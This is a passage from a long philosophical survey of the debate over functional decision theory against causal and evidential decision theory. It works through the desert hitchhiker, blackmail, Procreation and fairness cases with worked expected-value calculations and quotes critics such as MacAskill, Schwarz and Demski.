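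The objection to impossible suppositions does not rule out paying the driver. If the traveller had been a different kind of person, the driver would have seen a different kind of face, and supposing this does not require any mathematics to change. Barnett's policy-based theory recommends paying on this basis. The objection is stronger in the twin prisoner's dilemma when the twins' programs have separate origins, because one twin could have been a different kind of agent without the other changing. So one can give up impossible suppositions and still pay the driver, but one cannot keep all of FDT's intended results.

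### Whether CDT has the same problem

FDT's formula needs a graph that shows what depends on the decision function. MacAskill writes that without an account of how to draw this graph, FDT is "not a new decision theory so much as a promissory note". Demski, following an earlier paper by Yudkowsky, replies that CDT's formula also takes a graph as given.

This is true of the formulas, but Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT's formula rests on "shakier philosophical foundations". Pearl has explained how to discover causal structure from observation and experiment, but no one has done the same for subjunctive dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

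Demski wonders whether the causal structure is easier to learn. A robot that repeatedly plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact simulation of itself will see the simulation match its every move. It might more readily conclude that it controls the simulation than that the two programs run independently on separate computers. But what the robot learns depends on how it experiments. If it varies its moves with a random-number program that the simulation also runs, the moves will still match. If it tosses a real coin that the simulation can't copy, they will match only half the time. The coin is the better experiment by the usual standards of causal research, and from it the robot would conclude that it doesn't control the simulation. A defender of FDT has to explain why an experiment that breaks the link between the moves is the wrong guide to choices that leave it intact. She can say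 that the robot's ordinary moves come from its program and the moves chosen by the coin don't, but this assumes the kind of dependence she was hoping to discover.

Demski first made the stronger claim that CDT's suppositions are also mathematical, since physics is mathematics. A commenter pointed out that one can describe a physical system by equations, imagine a sudden change in its state, and calculate what happens next. The sudden change violates a physical law, but the result is well defined. Demski agreed and withdrew the argument. CDT's defenders therefore have less to explain than FDT's do, but they still have to explain which facts to hold fixed.

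### When two devices compute the same thing

Even if someone supplied the missing account of impossible suppositions, the agent would still need to know which processes in the world compute her decision function. MacAskill doubts that there is any fact about this. He imagines a foreign calculator that works like an ordinary one but reverses the sign of every answer, so it displays −4 for 2 + 2. If its makers use the minus sign in the usual way, it computes something different from an ordinary calculator. If they write positive numbers with a minus sign and negative numbers without one, it computes the same thing in another notation. The machinery is the same in both cases, so what the calculator computes depends on how one interprets the display.

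Interpretation seems to make it too easy to say that two processes run the same algorithm. On most accounts, a physical process runs an algorithm if one can map its states onto the algorithm's steps, and a complicated process allows many such mappings. MacAskill suggests that some part of the American economy might happen to match an agent's algorithm. If so, the agent would have to imagine the economy changing whenever she imagined choosing differently. Demski agrees that a good account should rule this out and calls it one of the main obstacles to finding one.

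*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* is the fullest reply to this objection in the exchange that Bentham's Bulldog began. Its author doesn't try to define when two algorithms are the same. The agent looks instead for a relabelling that she can test and use. Let f be her decision function, g some process in the world, and φ a reversible way of translating the inputs and outputs of one into those of the other. The two match if

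g(φ(x)) = φ(f(x))

for every input x that matters. With MacAskill's calculators, φ leaves the sums alone and reverses the sign of the answers. An ordinary calculator gives 4 for 2 + 2, the foreign one gives −4, and φ turns one into the other, whatever the minus sign means to anybody.

The procedure, called p-FDT, has four steps. The agent first works out CDT's choice and its expected utility. She then searches for processes that probably match her own decision-making. For each one, she calculates which choice would be best if the process matched, allowing for the chance that it doesn't. Finally, she adopts the best of these choices if its expected utility is higher than that of CDT's choice. Otherwise she makes CDT's choice.

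The agent can test a match as a programmer would, by giving both processes the same varied inputs and trying to make them produce different outputs. This rules out the worst invented matches. Anyone can draw up a table that pairs ten past coin tosses with ten of the agent's past choices, but it will be useless for the eleventh toss. The author adds that nobody has proposed a mapping between a person's brain and the economy that she could use to her advantage.

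p-FDT replaces "the same algorithm" with "a match the agent can find", so it counts only the dependencies the agent discovers, whereas FDT was meant to count everything that depends on the decision function. Two people in identical situations may therefore rightly choose differently because one is better at searching, a consequence the author accepts. The four steps also leave open whether the agent calculates before or after updating, which determines whether the hitchhiker pays. Once she is in the city, keeping the money is worth 1,000,000 under CDT, and no match with the driver's reasoning can improve on that. She will pay only if she compares the options by their prior expected values.

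Allowing for doubt about a match is the most useful part of the proposal. Let q be the traveller's probability that the driver's forecast tracks her decision function with 99% accuracy. Suppose that he otherwise rescues half of all travellers at random. Paying then has an advantage of

979,010q − 500(1 − q)

which is positive once q exceeds about 0.05%. She should pay, as judged beforehand, even if she thinks there is only one chance in 1,900 that her choice and his forecast are linked. Under mechanical blackmail the same sort of doubt has the opposite effect. If the blackmailer would threaten her regardless unless his forecast tracks her decision function perfectly, refusing is better only if she is more than 99.9% sure that it does.

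These figures assume that there is a fact she is unsure about. If MacAskill is right that there is no such fact, q is not the probability of anything. An agent can avoid this problem by treating q as the probability that a match will survive further tests, but that is a weaker relation than the dependence Yudkowsky and Soares describe.

### Sharp changes of verdict

MacAskill also objects that a trivial physical difference can change what FDT recommends. In one version of his case, a process such as a lesion makes people take one box and also determines whether box B is full, and FDT recommends taking both boxes. In the other, another agent looks at the lesion and fills the box accordingly. MacAskill assumes that FDT then recommends taking one box, and finds it arbitrary that the other agent's presence should matter so much. Vaniver replies that it needn't matter, since the chooser's decision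 function still doesn't determine the lesion. That seems correct, and it means that FDT recommends taking both boxes in both versions.

MacAskill's other example is harder to dismiss. It is a long series of cases in which the lesion gradually becomes more complicated until it works like a predictor reasoning about the agent. Somewhere in the series, FDT must switch from recommending two boxes to recommending one.

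Demski and Vaniver both reply that every theory has sharp switches. If one hotel slowly raises its price, a one-penny increase will at some point make a traveller switch to another, but by then she hardly cares which hotel she gets. In MacAskill's series, a tiny change in the lesion could change the advantage of one-boxing from −1,000 to 979,000. The hotel is a good comparison only if dependence also grows gradually. It does in p-FDT, where q can rise smoothly from 0 to 1 along the series and the agent is indifferent at the point where she switches. If two processes either compute the same function or don't, MacAskill's complaint stands.

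### One rescue and four drivers

MacAskill also objects that few real predictors run anything like the agent's algorithm. A predictor might instead know that Scots tend to take one box and the English two, or know the agent's past behaviour, or paint a box her favourite colour and expect her to take it. He concludes that FDT will recommend two-boxing in the vast majority of Newcomb cases, although one-boxing was supposed to be its main attraction.

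To test this in the desert case, suppose four drivers are equally good at telling payers from refusers, but each uses a different method. The traveller knows her driver's method and cares only about her life and her money.

| What the driver relies on | Does FDT have a determinate verdict? |
|---|---|
| A simulation of her reasoning | Yes, she pays |
| Her face | Yes, she pays, if her face shows what she will decide |
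| Her past conduct | No, not without a further rule |
| Her nationality | Yes, she keeps the money, with a rare exception |

The driver who runs a simulation is the easiest case. His program works through the traveller's own reasoning about what to do in the city, so if her decision function returned "refuse", the program would too. Differences in notation don't matter, because she can translate between them. The verdict would change only if she could tell whether she was the simulated traveller. According to *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, she should then pay if simulated and refuse if real.

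Her expression reveals what she expects to do to the driver who reads faces, even though he computes nothing like her decision function. As before, FDT recommends paying if she can foresee her own choice reasonably well. If he looks only at features she was born with, such as the set of her jaw, his forecast doesn't depend on her decision and she should keep the money.

The July post expresses more doubt about human judges of character. According to the post, an agent in Newcomb's problem facing a shrewd person with good instincts would usually take both boxes, because gut feeling is limited. This is hard to reconcile with the payoffs. Against someone who is right only 60% of the time, one-boxing has an expected payoff of 600,000 and two-boxing 401,000, provided that the person succeeds by following the agent's reasoning. Two-boxing is better if the person's instincts pick up almost only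 fixed traits.

The driver who consults records raises Schwarz's question about problems P and P′ for FDT. Suppose he rescues 99% of travellers who have always repaid their debts and 1% of the rest, and this traveller has always repaid hers. Her decision function produced those repayments, but for other creditors and other sums. If it returned "refuse" in the city, would it also have returned "refuse" back then? Let v be the probability that it would have, and that her record would be bad as a result. Refusing is worth 990,000 − 980,000v and paying is worth 989,010, so paying is better if v is more than about 0.1%.

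Very little dependence is enough to make her pay, but FDT has no rule for finding v. She could argue that both decisions rest on the same thought about promises, which would make v large, or that she repaid earlier debts because lenders could sue her, which would make v zero. If she took up FDT only last week, her older repayments came from some other way of deciding, so what the driver learns from them doesn't depend on how she decides now. Someone applying FDT has to decide how finely to divide problems before the theory gives an answer.

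In a simpler case, the driver predicts by nationality. Suppose 1,000 Scottish and 1,000 English travellers are stranded, and 900 of the Scots would pay but only 100 of the English. The driver takes all the Scots and leaves the English to die. As a result, 90% of payers survive and only 10% of refusers do, yet each traveller's survival depends only on nationality, not on whether she would pay. FDT recommends keeping the money, as it does when a driver judges travellers by their clothes. Several of MacAskill's readers think two-boxing is obviously right in his version of the case.

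This weakens MacAskill's objection. He says the intuition for one-boxing never depended on how the predictor works. But once the agent knows her nationality, one-boxers of that nationality do no better than two-boxers of the same nationality. His objection still applies to an agent who doesn't know what the predictor bases his prediction on, or who must guess which of her traits the predictor has noticed.

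Demski mentions that some Scots may pay because they reason as the traveller does, having read the same story as children. If a tenth of all Scots shared her reasoning and it led them to refuse, the proportion of payers would fall from 90% to 80%. A driver who takes any nationality with a majority of payers would still take Scots, so she could keep her money. If he required at least 85%, she and the others would lose their lift by refusing, so FDT would recommend paying.

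### A father who followed the same theory

Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* tests how far subjunctive dependence reaches when nobody makes a prediction, which none of the four drivers shows. In his case, *Procreation*, a man is deciding whether to have a child. He knows that being a parent would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than not exist. He also has reason to believe that his father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, his father would probably have had none, and the man himself would not exist. So FDT recommends that he have a child, even though he will be miserable.

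Suppose a happy life without children is worth 100 to the son, a miserable life with children 20, and not existing 0. Let d be the probability that he would exist anyway if FDT advised against children, perhaps because his father misapplied the theory. Having a child is then worth 20 and not having one is worth 100d, so FDT recommends having a child if d is below 20%. The calculation is the same as in the driver case, with the father in place of the driver and the son's lost happiness in place of the payment.

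But the father knew nothing about his son and merely used the same theory, so he wasn't predicting anything, whereas the driver's decision at least responds to something about the traveller. Updating makes a difference here, as it did in the desert, because a man who takes his own existence as given has no reason to secure it. The case also separates theories that had the same result for the driver. Under CDT without updating, the son evaluates the effects of his own decision rule, which had no influence on his father, so he stays childless. Under the evidential and functional theories without updating, he has the child. *Procreation* is therefore a purer test of subjunctive dependence than the hitchhiker case.

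A commenter on Schwarz's post argues that the case can't arise. If the father really faced the same choice, his own father must also have followed FDT, and so on back. The first ancestor had no such father, so he had no reason to make himself miserable by having children, and none of his descendants would exist. Schwarz answers that he meant the links to be only probable, and that he can't see any sense in which FDT's followers do better here, even on average.

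The commenter's argument also fails for another reason. A decision function takes beliefs as inputs, so the father need only have *believed* that his own father followed FDT. If the line began with a man who believed this falsely, or who had a child by accident, everyone after him could face Schwarz's problem. The regress does show how exactly the father's problem must match the son's. If the father had no such belief about the grandfather, he was solving a different problem, and the son can suppose a different answer to his own problem without supposing that he was never born. Whether he may do so depends again on how closely FDT's output in one problem is connected to its output in another.

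Yudkowsky and Soares probably would not want to limit the theory's scope. They tell the agent to ask what the entire universe would look like if the FDT algorithm behaved differently, and the universe includes her parents. A defender of FDT who finds the verdict absurd could count only processes that respond to the agent herself, as the driver does. The agent would still pay the driver, but she would lose FDT's reason for cooperating with a twin whose program someone else wrote independently, because that twin does not respond to her, just as the father did not respond to his son.

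## By what standard does one theory do better?

In *Procreation*, a man who follows FDT has a miserable life, while a man who follows CDT stays childless and happy. Yet the main argument for FDT is that its followers get more of what they want. Both claims can be true because "doing better" can mean getting more in one's current situation, over a lifetime, or on average, judged before one knows which situation one will face.

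### Two scores for the same threat

Suppose the blackmailer from the earlier example threatens everyone who would pay and, by mistake, 0.09% of those who would refuse. Among 100,000 payers, all receive the demand and lose $1,000 each, or $100 million in total. Among 100,000 refusers, 90 receive the demand and lose $1,000,000 each, or $90 million in total.

| People compared | Average loss per payer | Average loss per refuser |
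|---|---|---|
| Only those who have received the demand | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Everyone, before any demand goes out | $1,000 | $900 |

Payers do far better in the first row, and refusers do slightly better in the second. Schwarz is making the first comparison when he writes that someone who faces this choice fares "dramatically better" with CDT, while Yudkowsky and Soares rely on the second.

Schwarz explains the lifetime standard by asking which decision rule an engineer should build into an agent to maximize its utility over its whole life. The answer depends on what other situations the agent will face. Refusing saves $100 per blackmailer on average, so if a government fined followers of FDT $2,000, they would have to meet more than 20 blackmailers to come out ahead. Individual results also differ widely from the average. If each person meets one blackmailer, 99.91% of refusers end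 up $1,000 richer than a payer, and 0.09% end up $999,000 poorer.

Replying to a reader, Schwarz proposed judging theories by their results across a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how the agent came to face them. He thinks selfish followers of CDT generally do better by this standard, but admits he can't prove that it is the right test. It gives a refuser who has received a demand as much weight as a payer who has received one, although such refusers are more than 1,000 times rarer. A defender of CDT will say that this rarity is irrelevant to what a refuser should do once she has received the demand.

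James, the reader who defended FDT's verdict on small demands, suggested treating each thought experiment as a computer program that takes a strategy as input and returns a score. He claimed that only FDT passes all such tests. Schwarz answered that someone still has to decide what counts as passing. One could write a program for either row of the table, and a different theory would do better on each.

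MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* finds several of these standards in Yudkowsky and Soares's paper. Most often, he thinks, they ask which decision-making procedure would bring an agent the most utility over her life. He contrasts this with the kind of criterion CDT and EDT offer, which judges individual acts. In chess, checkmate determines who has won, and rules of thumb such as not bringing out the queen too early can help a player win without being the standard by which we judge a move. MacAskill adds that none of the three theories would be the most useful procedure for a human being, since nobody could do the calculations constantly.

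### Precommitment, information and utility

Yudkowsky and Soares defend one-boxing in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem with arguments from precommitment, the value of information and the utility that agents achieve. The same arguments apply to paying the driver.

The argument from precommitment, given earlier for Newcomb's problem, is that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it is also rational to act as though one had. A defender of CDT replies that signing the contract changes the forecast, but acting as though one had signed it does not, because the forecast has already been made.

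Demski extends the argument in his comments on MacAskill's essay. An agent choosing a procedure for her *later* problems would often prefer FDT to CDT by CDT's own standard, whereas an agent who follows FDT would keep it. But CDT doesn't recommend converting to FDT completely. Suppose the driver formed his opinion of the traveller last week, and today she can rewrite her decision procedure. CDT gives her no reason to include paying him, because nothing she does today affects the opinion he has already formed. It is also doubtful how much a theory gains by endorsing itself, since the rule "always keep this rule" does so too.

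The argument from the value of information is strongest against EDT. In the transparent version, an agent following EDT takes both boxes if she can see that box B is full, so she expects only $11,000 with a 99% accurate predictor. If she wore a blindfold and the predictor knew it, she would take one box and expect $990,000. Before the forecast, she would pay up to $979,000 for the blindfold. Yudkowsky and Soares think a rational agent should never have to pay to avoid learning something.

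Under CDT the blindfold is worthless, because she takes both boxes with or without it. But a follower of CDT may avoid information in other cases. If a victim would pay a blackmailer, she is better off having her post destroyed unread, provided the blackmailer knows about it, because he gains nothing by threatening someone who will never read his demand. A causal theorist can explain this without admitting any irrationality, since knowledge harms the victim here only because someone else responds to her having it.

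FDT doesn't entirely escape this problem, although Yudkowsky and Soares claim that an agent who follows it never assigns negative value to information. If a blackmailer predicts her policy correctly 99% of the time, FDT recommends paying, at an average cost of $990. If he were certain that she never read her post, he would leave her alone, so she too would pay up to $990 to have it destroyed. Their claim therefore holds only if the blackmailer can predict her policy as reliably as he can tell whether she reads her post.

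Yudkowsky and Soares think the argument from utility gives the other two arguments their force. They say that supporters of all three theories would be delighted to learn that a beloved daughter followed FDT, because she would get more out of life. They argue that it would then be strange if another theory were correct and parents had to hide textbooks about it from their children.

MacAskill replies that which theory a parent should hope their child follows depends on the world and on what the parent knows. If his daughter might carry a gene that causes both cancer and a taste for smoking, he would hope that she followed EDT, because that would be good news about her genes. If he knew that she didn't carry it, he would hope that she followed CDT and enjoyed smoking. If he had seen what was in box B and she hadn't, he would want her to take both boxes. And if people burned followers of FDT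 at the stake, he would hope that she followed any other theory.

His example of the box shows why the argument from utility can't settle the dispute. A parent who knows nothing about the problems his daughter will face will hope she follows the theory with the best prior expected value, but once he sees her standing in front of a bomb, he will hope that she pays the $100. The argument therefore favours FDT only if we consult him before he learns which problem she faces.

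### When a problem is fair

Any theory will do badly if someone sets out to punish its followers. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with "alphabetical decision theory", under which an agent chooses whichever act comes first alphabetically. This is a terrible theory, but its followers would do well if a predictor rewarded them and punished everyone else. Two-boxers often say that Newcomb's predictor likewise rewards people for being irrational.

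Yudkowsky and Soares reply that Newcomb's predictor gives the million to anyone who predictably takes one box, however she reaches that decision. They call a problem *fair* if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in the problem at hand. They know of no fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival theory, but they concede they can't yet define fairness precisely.

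Yudkowsky and Soares use a game to show why fairness is hard to define. Someone has a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The original agent always loses, while CDT and EDT agents may win. The game is fair by the informal definition, because the outcome depends only on how each player acts, but it clearly puts the original at a disadvantage. Yudkowsky and Soares would rather compare her with a CDT agent who has to act differently from a copy of himself. They don't know how to translate problems in this way in general.

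A case that a reader suggested in 2020 in the discussion below Schwarz's post, and that Schwarz worked out in detail, shows how much depends on such translations. On Monday, Alice pays Fred $20. On Friday, she asks him to give back $9, which she can't force him to do. She convinces him that before paying him she had worked out what FDT would recommend on Friday. The answer, that he should return the $9, amused her so much that she paid him $20 instead of $10.

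If Fred follows FDT, he compares $11 with $10 and returns the $9. If he follows CDT, he keeps all $20. The CDT follower does better by $9, and the problem seems fair because Alice doesn't ask which theory Fred follows. But if we change the problem so that Alice studies whichever theory Fred follows, she pays a CDT follower only $10 on Monday because he would keep the money, and an FDT follower ends up $1 ahead.

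We can translate *Procreation* in the same way. In 2022, another reader complained that the case gives followers of the two theories different payoffs, because only the FDT follower's existence depends on his own theory's advice. Suppose instead that each father followed the same theory as his son. With the earlier figures, the son who follows FDT gets 20. If a son whose father followed CDT has a probability d of existing, he gets 100d on average, which is less than 20 if d is below 20%. But any son who does exist and follows CDT gets 100, so the comparison again depends on whether we count only people who are already in the situation.

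Schwarz's main objection to the notion of fairness is that its definition doesn't explain what "depends" means. In his view, defenders of CDT will deny that Newcomb's problem is fair, because the outcome also depends on what is in the opaque box, which the agent can't control. Defenders of EDT will count evidential dependence as dependence, and by that standard EDT often does better than FDT. He knows of no neutral criterion by which FDT does best in every fair problem.

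Bentham's Bulldog imagines a predictor who puts a million dollars in a box for anyone who would take two boxes in Newcomb's problem and nothing for anyone who would take one. He considers Newcomb's problem unfair in the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that his predictor rewards people for what they would do in a different problem, whereas in Newcomb's problem the agent could have had the million by choosing differently there and then. But CDT denies that choosing differently would have got the agent the million. The difference between the problems is real, but it supports FDT only for someone who already thinks the prediction would have varied with the choice.

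### The best plan for a whole game tree

Demski's game trees offer a more exact standard that doesn't require a definition of fairness. In a one-player tree, a strategy assigns an act to every state of information the player could be in. Its score is its average result, weighted by the probabilities that define the problem. As in the bomb case, FDT picks the strategy with the highest score, while CDT picks the best act from each point onward.

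In the table of payers and refusers, the first row scores only the part of the tree that begins when the demand arrives, and the second row scores the whole tree. Such a tree contains acts, chance events and payoffs, but it can't include a reward for *following* a particular theory, so Demski says it can't represent an unfair problem.

MacAskill objects that prior expected value is a poor standard even for choosing lunch. Suppose he used to think he preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus, but has since tasted both and learned that he prefers hummus. He says avocado is the better choice by his prior, but he should obviously choose hummus. Demski replies that MacAskill should have scored a strategy rather than an act. If the sandwich he prefers is worth 10 and the other 6, and his prior gives a 60% chance that he prefers avocado, always choosing avocado scores 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 6 = 8.4, while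 choosing whichever he turns out to prefer scores 10. The best strategy is therefore to choose hummus once he has learned that he prefers it.

This answers the example well. Choosing the best strategy gives a different result from updating before each choice only when what the agent would do in one situation affects how likely she is to reach that situation, or what happens to her in another.

The tree doesn't settle the dispute, however, because someone has to decide how to represent the prediction in it. Chance events in an ordinary tree have fixed probabilities. If the blackmailer's forecast were one of them, refusing would not make a demand less likely, and the best strategy would be to pay. To get FDT's verdict, the forecast has to depend on the victim's strategy. The tree could treat a simulated agent's choice as another of her own moves, or it could have her choose a policy before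 the blackmailer makes his forecast. A defender of CDT can accept the tree in which she chooses a policy first and still deny that its best policy should guide a victim who is already reading the demand.

Demski grants that the model leaves out multiplayer problems and uncertainty about mathematics, and that the original paper should have included a simple setting of this kind. MacAskill finds it striking that the paper never mentions prior expected value as its standard. Within its limits, Demski's version makes the claim for FDT precise. An agent who chooses the best strategy for the whole tree does at least as well as an agent who chooses any other, judged by the probabilities that define the problem.

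### A rational disposition that leads to irrational acts

The philosopher David Gauthier tried to connect the two standards long before FDT. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he compared *straightforward maximisers*, who always choose the act that is best for them, with *constrained maximisers*, who cooperate with people they expect to cooperate in return. He assumed that people can partly see each other's dispositions.

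Suppose two people each earn $1,000,000 if they cooperate and $1,000 if neither does. Someone who exploits a cooperator gets $1,001,000 and leaves her with nothing. Half the population are constrained maximisers and half are straightforward maximisers. Let p be the probability that two constrained maximisers who meet recognise each other and cooperate, and q the probability that a straightforward maximiser fools a constrained one when they meet. In all other cases, neither person cooperates. Constrained maximisers do better on average if 499,500p is greater than 500,500q, so they need to recognise each other only about 0.2% more often than straightforward maximisers fool them. As with the driver in the desert, a slight ability to read people is enough when the stakes are high.

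Gauthier concluded that it is rational to be a constrained maximiser, and therefore rational to cooperate when that disposition requires it. Schwarz notes that this view closely resembles FDT. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), Gauthier defended a narrower principle, that one should carry out a plan only if one still expects to do better than if one had never adopted it. Paying the driver passes this test, since without her plan to pay the traveller would probably have died in the desert. Carrying out a threat that has failed does not, because it leaves the person who made the threat worse off than if she had never made it. By the same test, a victim who planned to refuse but receives the blackmailer's demand should pay, since a payer would have lost only $1,000. So one can hold that paying the driver is rational without having to accept ruin by a blackmailer.

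In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001), a reply to Gauthier, Parfit denied that if it is rational to acquire a disposition, it must be rational to act on it. It can be rational for someone to make himself ignore threats, since others who notice will stop threatening him. But a neighbour might still threaten him with a bomb that would kill them both. On Parfit's view, ignoring this threat is irrational if the person threatened knows that doing so will lead to disaster, even if it was rational to acquire the disposition.

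MacAskill turns this separation into a general theory. Under his *global* CDT, one evaluates acts, characters, rules and anything else by whether they have the best expected effects. In a prisoner's dilemma, defecting may then be the right act even though the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates, if others can tell what sort of person she is or will meet her again. He thinks the label "rational irrationality" is misleading, because the act is irrational and only the disposition is rational.

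Under global CDT, the stranded traveller should be someone who pays, but once she is at the cash machine she should keep the money. Nobody can reliably do both, so a person of the right character will do the wrong thing. MacAskill accepts this, much as a utilitarian may accept that a person with the best motives will sometimes act wrongly. Demski replies that one can also evaluate what an agent's *algorithm* should return on a given input. If a predictor runs the same algorithm, the best output for someone who sees the bomb is "Left", even by the standards of global CDT. Evaluating algorithms, as FDT does, therefore makes sense within MacAskill's framework. But an agent who has to pick a box needs to know which evaluation to act on, and under global CDT the best act is still to take Right.

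In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, Elias Schmied argues that global CDT leaves a gap because a disposition or rule covers only the situations people anticipated when they formed it. Under the general commitment he recommends, the agent works out in each new situation what it would have been good to promise. But the agent has to make this commitment before knowing what it will require. One reader, for example, wondered whether he had just promised always to hold out for $9 when dividing $10 with someone else.

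Wei Dai objected that the post gives up too much, because he thinks it is premature to say that people should force their future selves to be irrational before anyone has ruled out the simpler view that one should always do what is rational. Schmied largely agrees. He presents the commitment as a way to start a conversation with people who find FDT absurd, not as his own view. In *Decision theory and metaphysics*, he describes it as a starting point for a series in which he defends the metaphysical claims that he thinks theories like FDT need.

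Philosophers who study planning have looked for a position between Gauthier's and Parfit's. In *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, Andreou examines arguments that a rational agent can be resolute, that is, can carry out a plan against her present preferences. According to some, it can be rational not to reconsider a plan. According to others, it can be rational to act on a beneficial way of deliberating even when it leads to an act one doesn't prefer. If one of these arguments succeeds, the traveller can rationally pay the driver without supposing that the driver's forecast depends on a mathematical function.

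### An agent with different preferences

Schwarz suggests another way to build an agent who does well in such cases: keep CDT and change what she cares about. His example is a prisoner's dilemma between a woman and her clone. If both confess, each gets five years in prison, and if both stay silent, each gets one. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten. A selfish follower of CDT confesses. If she cares about her clone's sentence as much as her own, silence becomes the dominant act. If the clone is silent, her own silence reduces their total sentence from ten years to two, and if the clone confesses, the total is ten either way.

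In the desert case, a modest sense of gratitude is enough for CDT to recommend paying, but it takes much stronger feelings for CDT to recommend refusing a threat. If a victim would lose $1,000,000 by refusing and $1,000 by paying, CDT recommends refusing only if avoiding submission is worth more than $999,000 to her.

A woman this proud would also defy the robber on the path, whom FDT recommends paying, and would lose $999,000 more than if she had paid. If pride saves her only $100 per blackmailer, as in the earlier example, it benefits her only if she meets more than 9,990 such blackmailers for every robber. Pride that made her defy only people who had predicted her response would avoid this loss, but it would have to match FDT's distinctions very closely.

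James complained that changing an agent's preferences blurs the distinction between her goals and her strategy. This objection matters if we want the best way to pursue *given* goals, which a decision theory is supposed to provide. Schwarz's proposal is better as an explanation of human behaviour. He observes that evolution could have produced cooperation and defiance by giving people pride and concern for others, without making them follow anything like FDT. His agent would still take both transparent boxes, but he thinks this hardly matters because such situations almost never arise.

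Similar situations may be easier to create than Schwarz supposed. In 2022, a reader's example about autopilots led him to imagine three human pilots who decide by majority vote whether to fly on or divert. All three reason from the same data, and there is a tiny chance that cosmic rays have affected one of them, in which case diverting would be best. One pilot's vote matters only if the other two disagree, and they will probably disagree only if something has gone wrong. Under CDT, each pilot therefore seems to have a reason to vote for diverting, and the plane diverts on every flight. Schwarz agreed that, intuitively, they should vote to fly on, as EDT recommends, and called the result "at first glance, perplexing". He didn't conclude that CDT is wrong, but in 2018 he had written that he knew of no case in which a properly stated CDT gives a problematic verdict.

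### Who accepts which view

In June 2026, Bentham's Bulldog claimed that no academic decision theorist accepts FDT. He had first made an exception for Ben Levinstein, Soares's co-author, but corrected this because Levinstein doesn't accept the theory. He argued that people should generally distrust a view that nearly all relevant experts reject after considering it at length, particularly if it appeals mainly to beginners.

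He reports no survey, and the survey of philosophers mentioned earlier asked only about the standard Newcomb's problem, where EDT also recommends one box. Some of his readers objected that he had defined experts too narrowly. One wrote that many accomplished philosophers now work partly at AI companies and independent research organisations, and that a significant share of them accept some version of FDT. This reader gave no names or figures either. Both claims could be true, since his is about specialists who publish in academic journals and the reader's includes people who work elsewhere.

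It is also unclear how many specialists have considered FDT at length. In 2019, MacAskill wrote that academic decision theorists had said little about it in public, and described himself as not much of a decision theorist. Schwarz has written about FDT in detail and rejects it. But he says that when he refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, he recommended letting them revise and resubmit it, and that the journal turned it down mainly because of its presentation.

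The idea that an agent should follow the plan she would have chosen in advance has some academic support, even if Bentham's Bulldog is right that nobody in the field accepts FDT itself. Besides Gauthier, Schwarz mentions Justin Fisher's disposition-based decision theory. Schmied considers Christopher Meacham's *cohesive* decision theory the most similar academic theory to FDT. It tells an agent to act as she would have bound herself to act. According to Schmied, it gives the same answer as FDT even in the bomb case, apart from disputes over what depends on what.

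Among the critics, Schwarz defends CDT, MacAskill favours its global version, and Bentham's Bulldog thinks CDT is probably correct. Arif Ahmed and Huw Price defend EDT. Demski and Dai prefer updateless theories, and Demski treats FDT as a loose name for a family that includes these theories. He defends the standard of prior expected value more confidently than he defends any particular account of how a prediction depends on a mathematical function.
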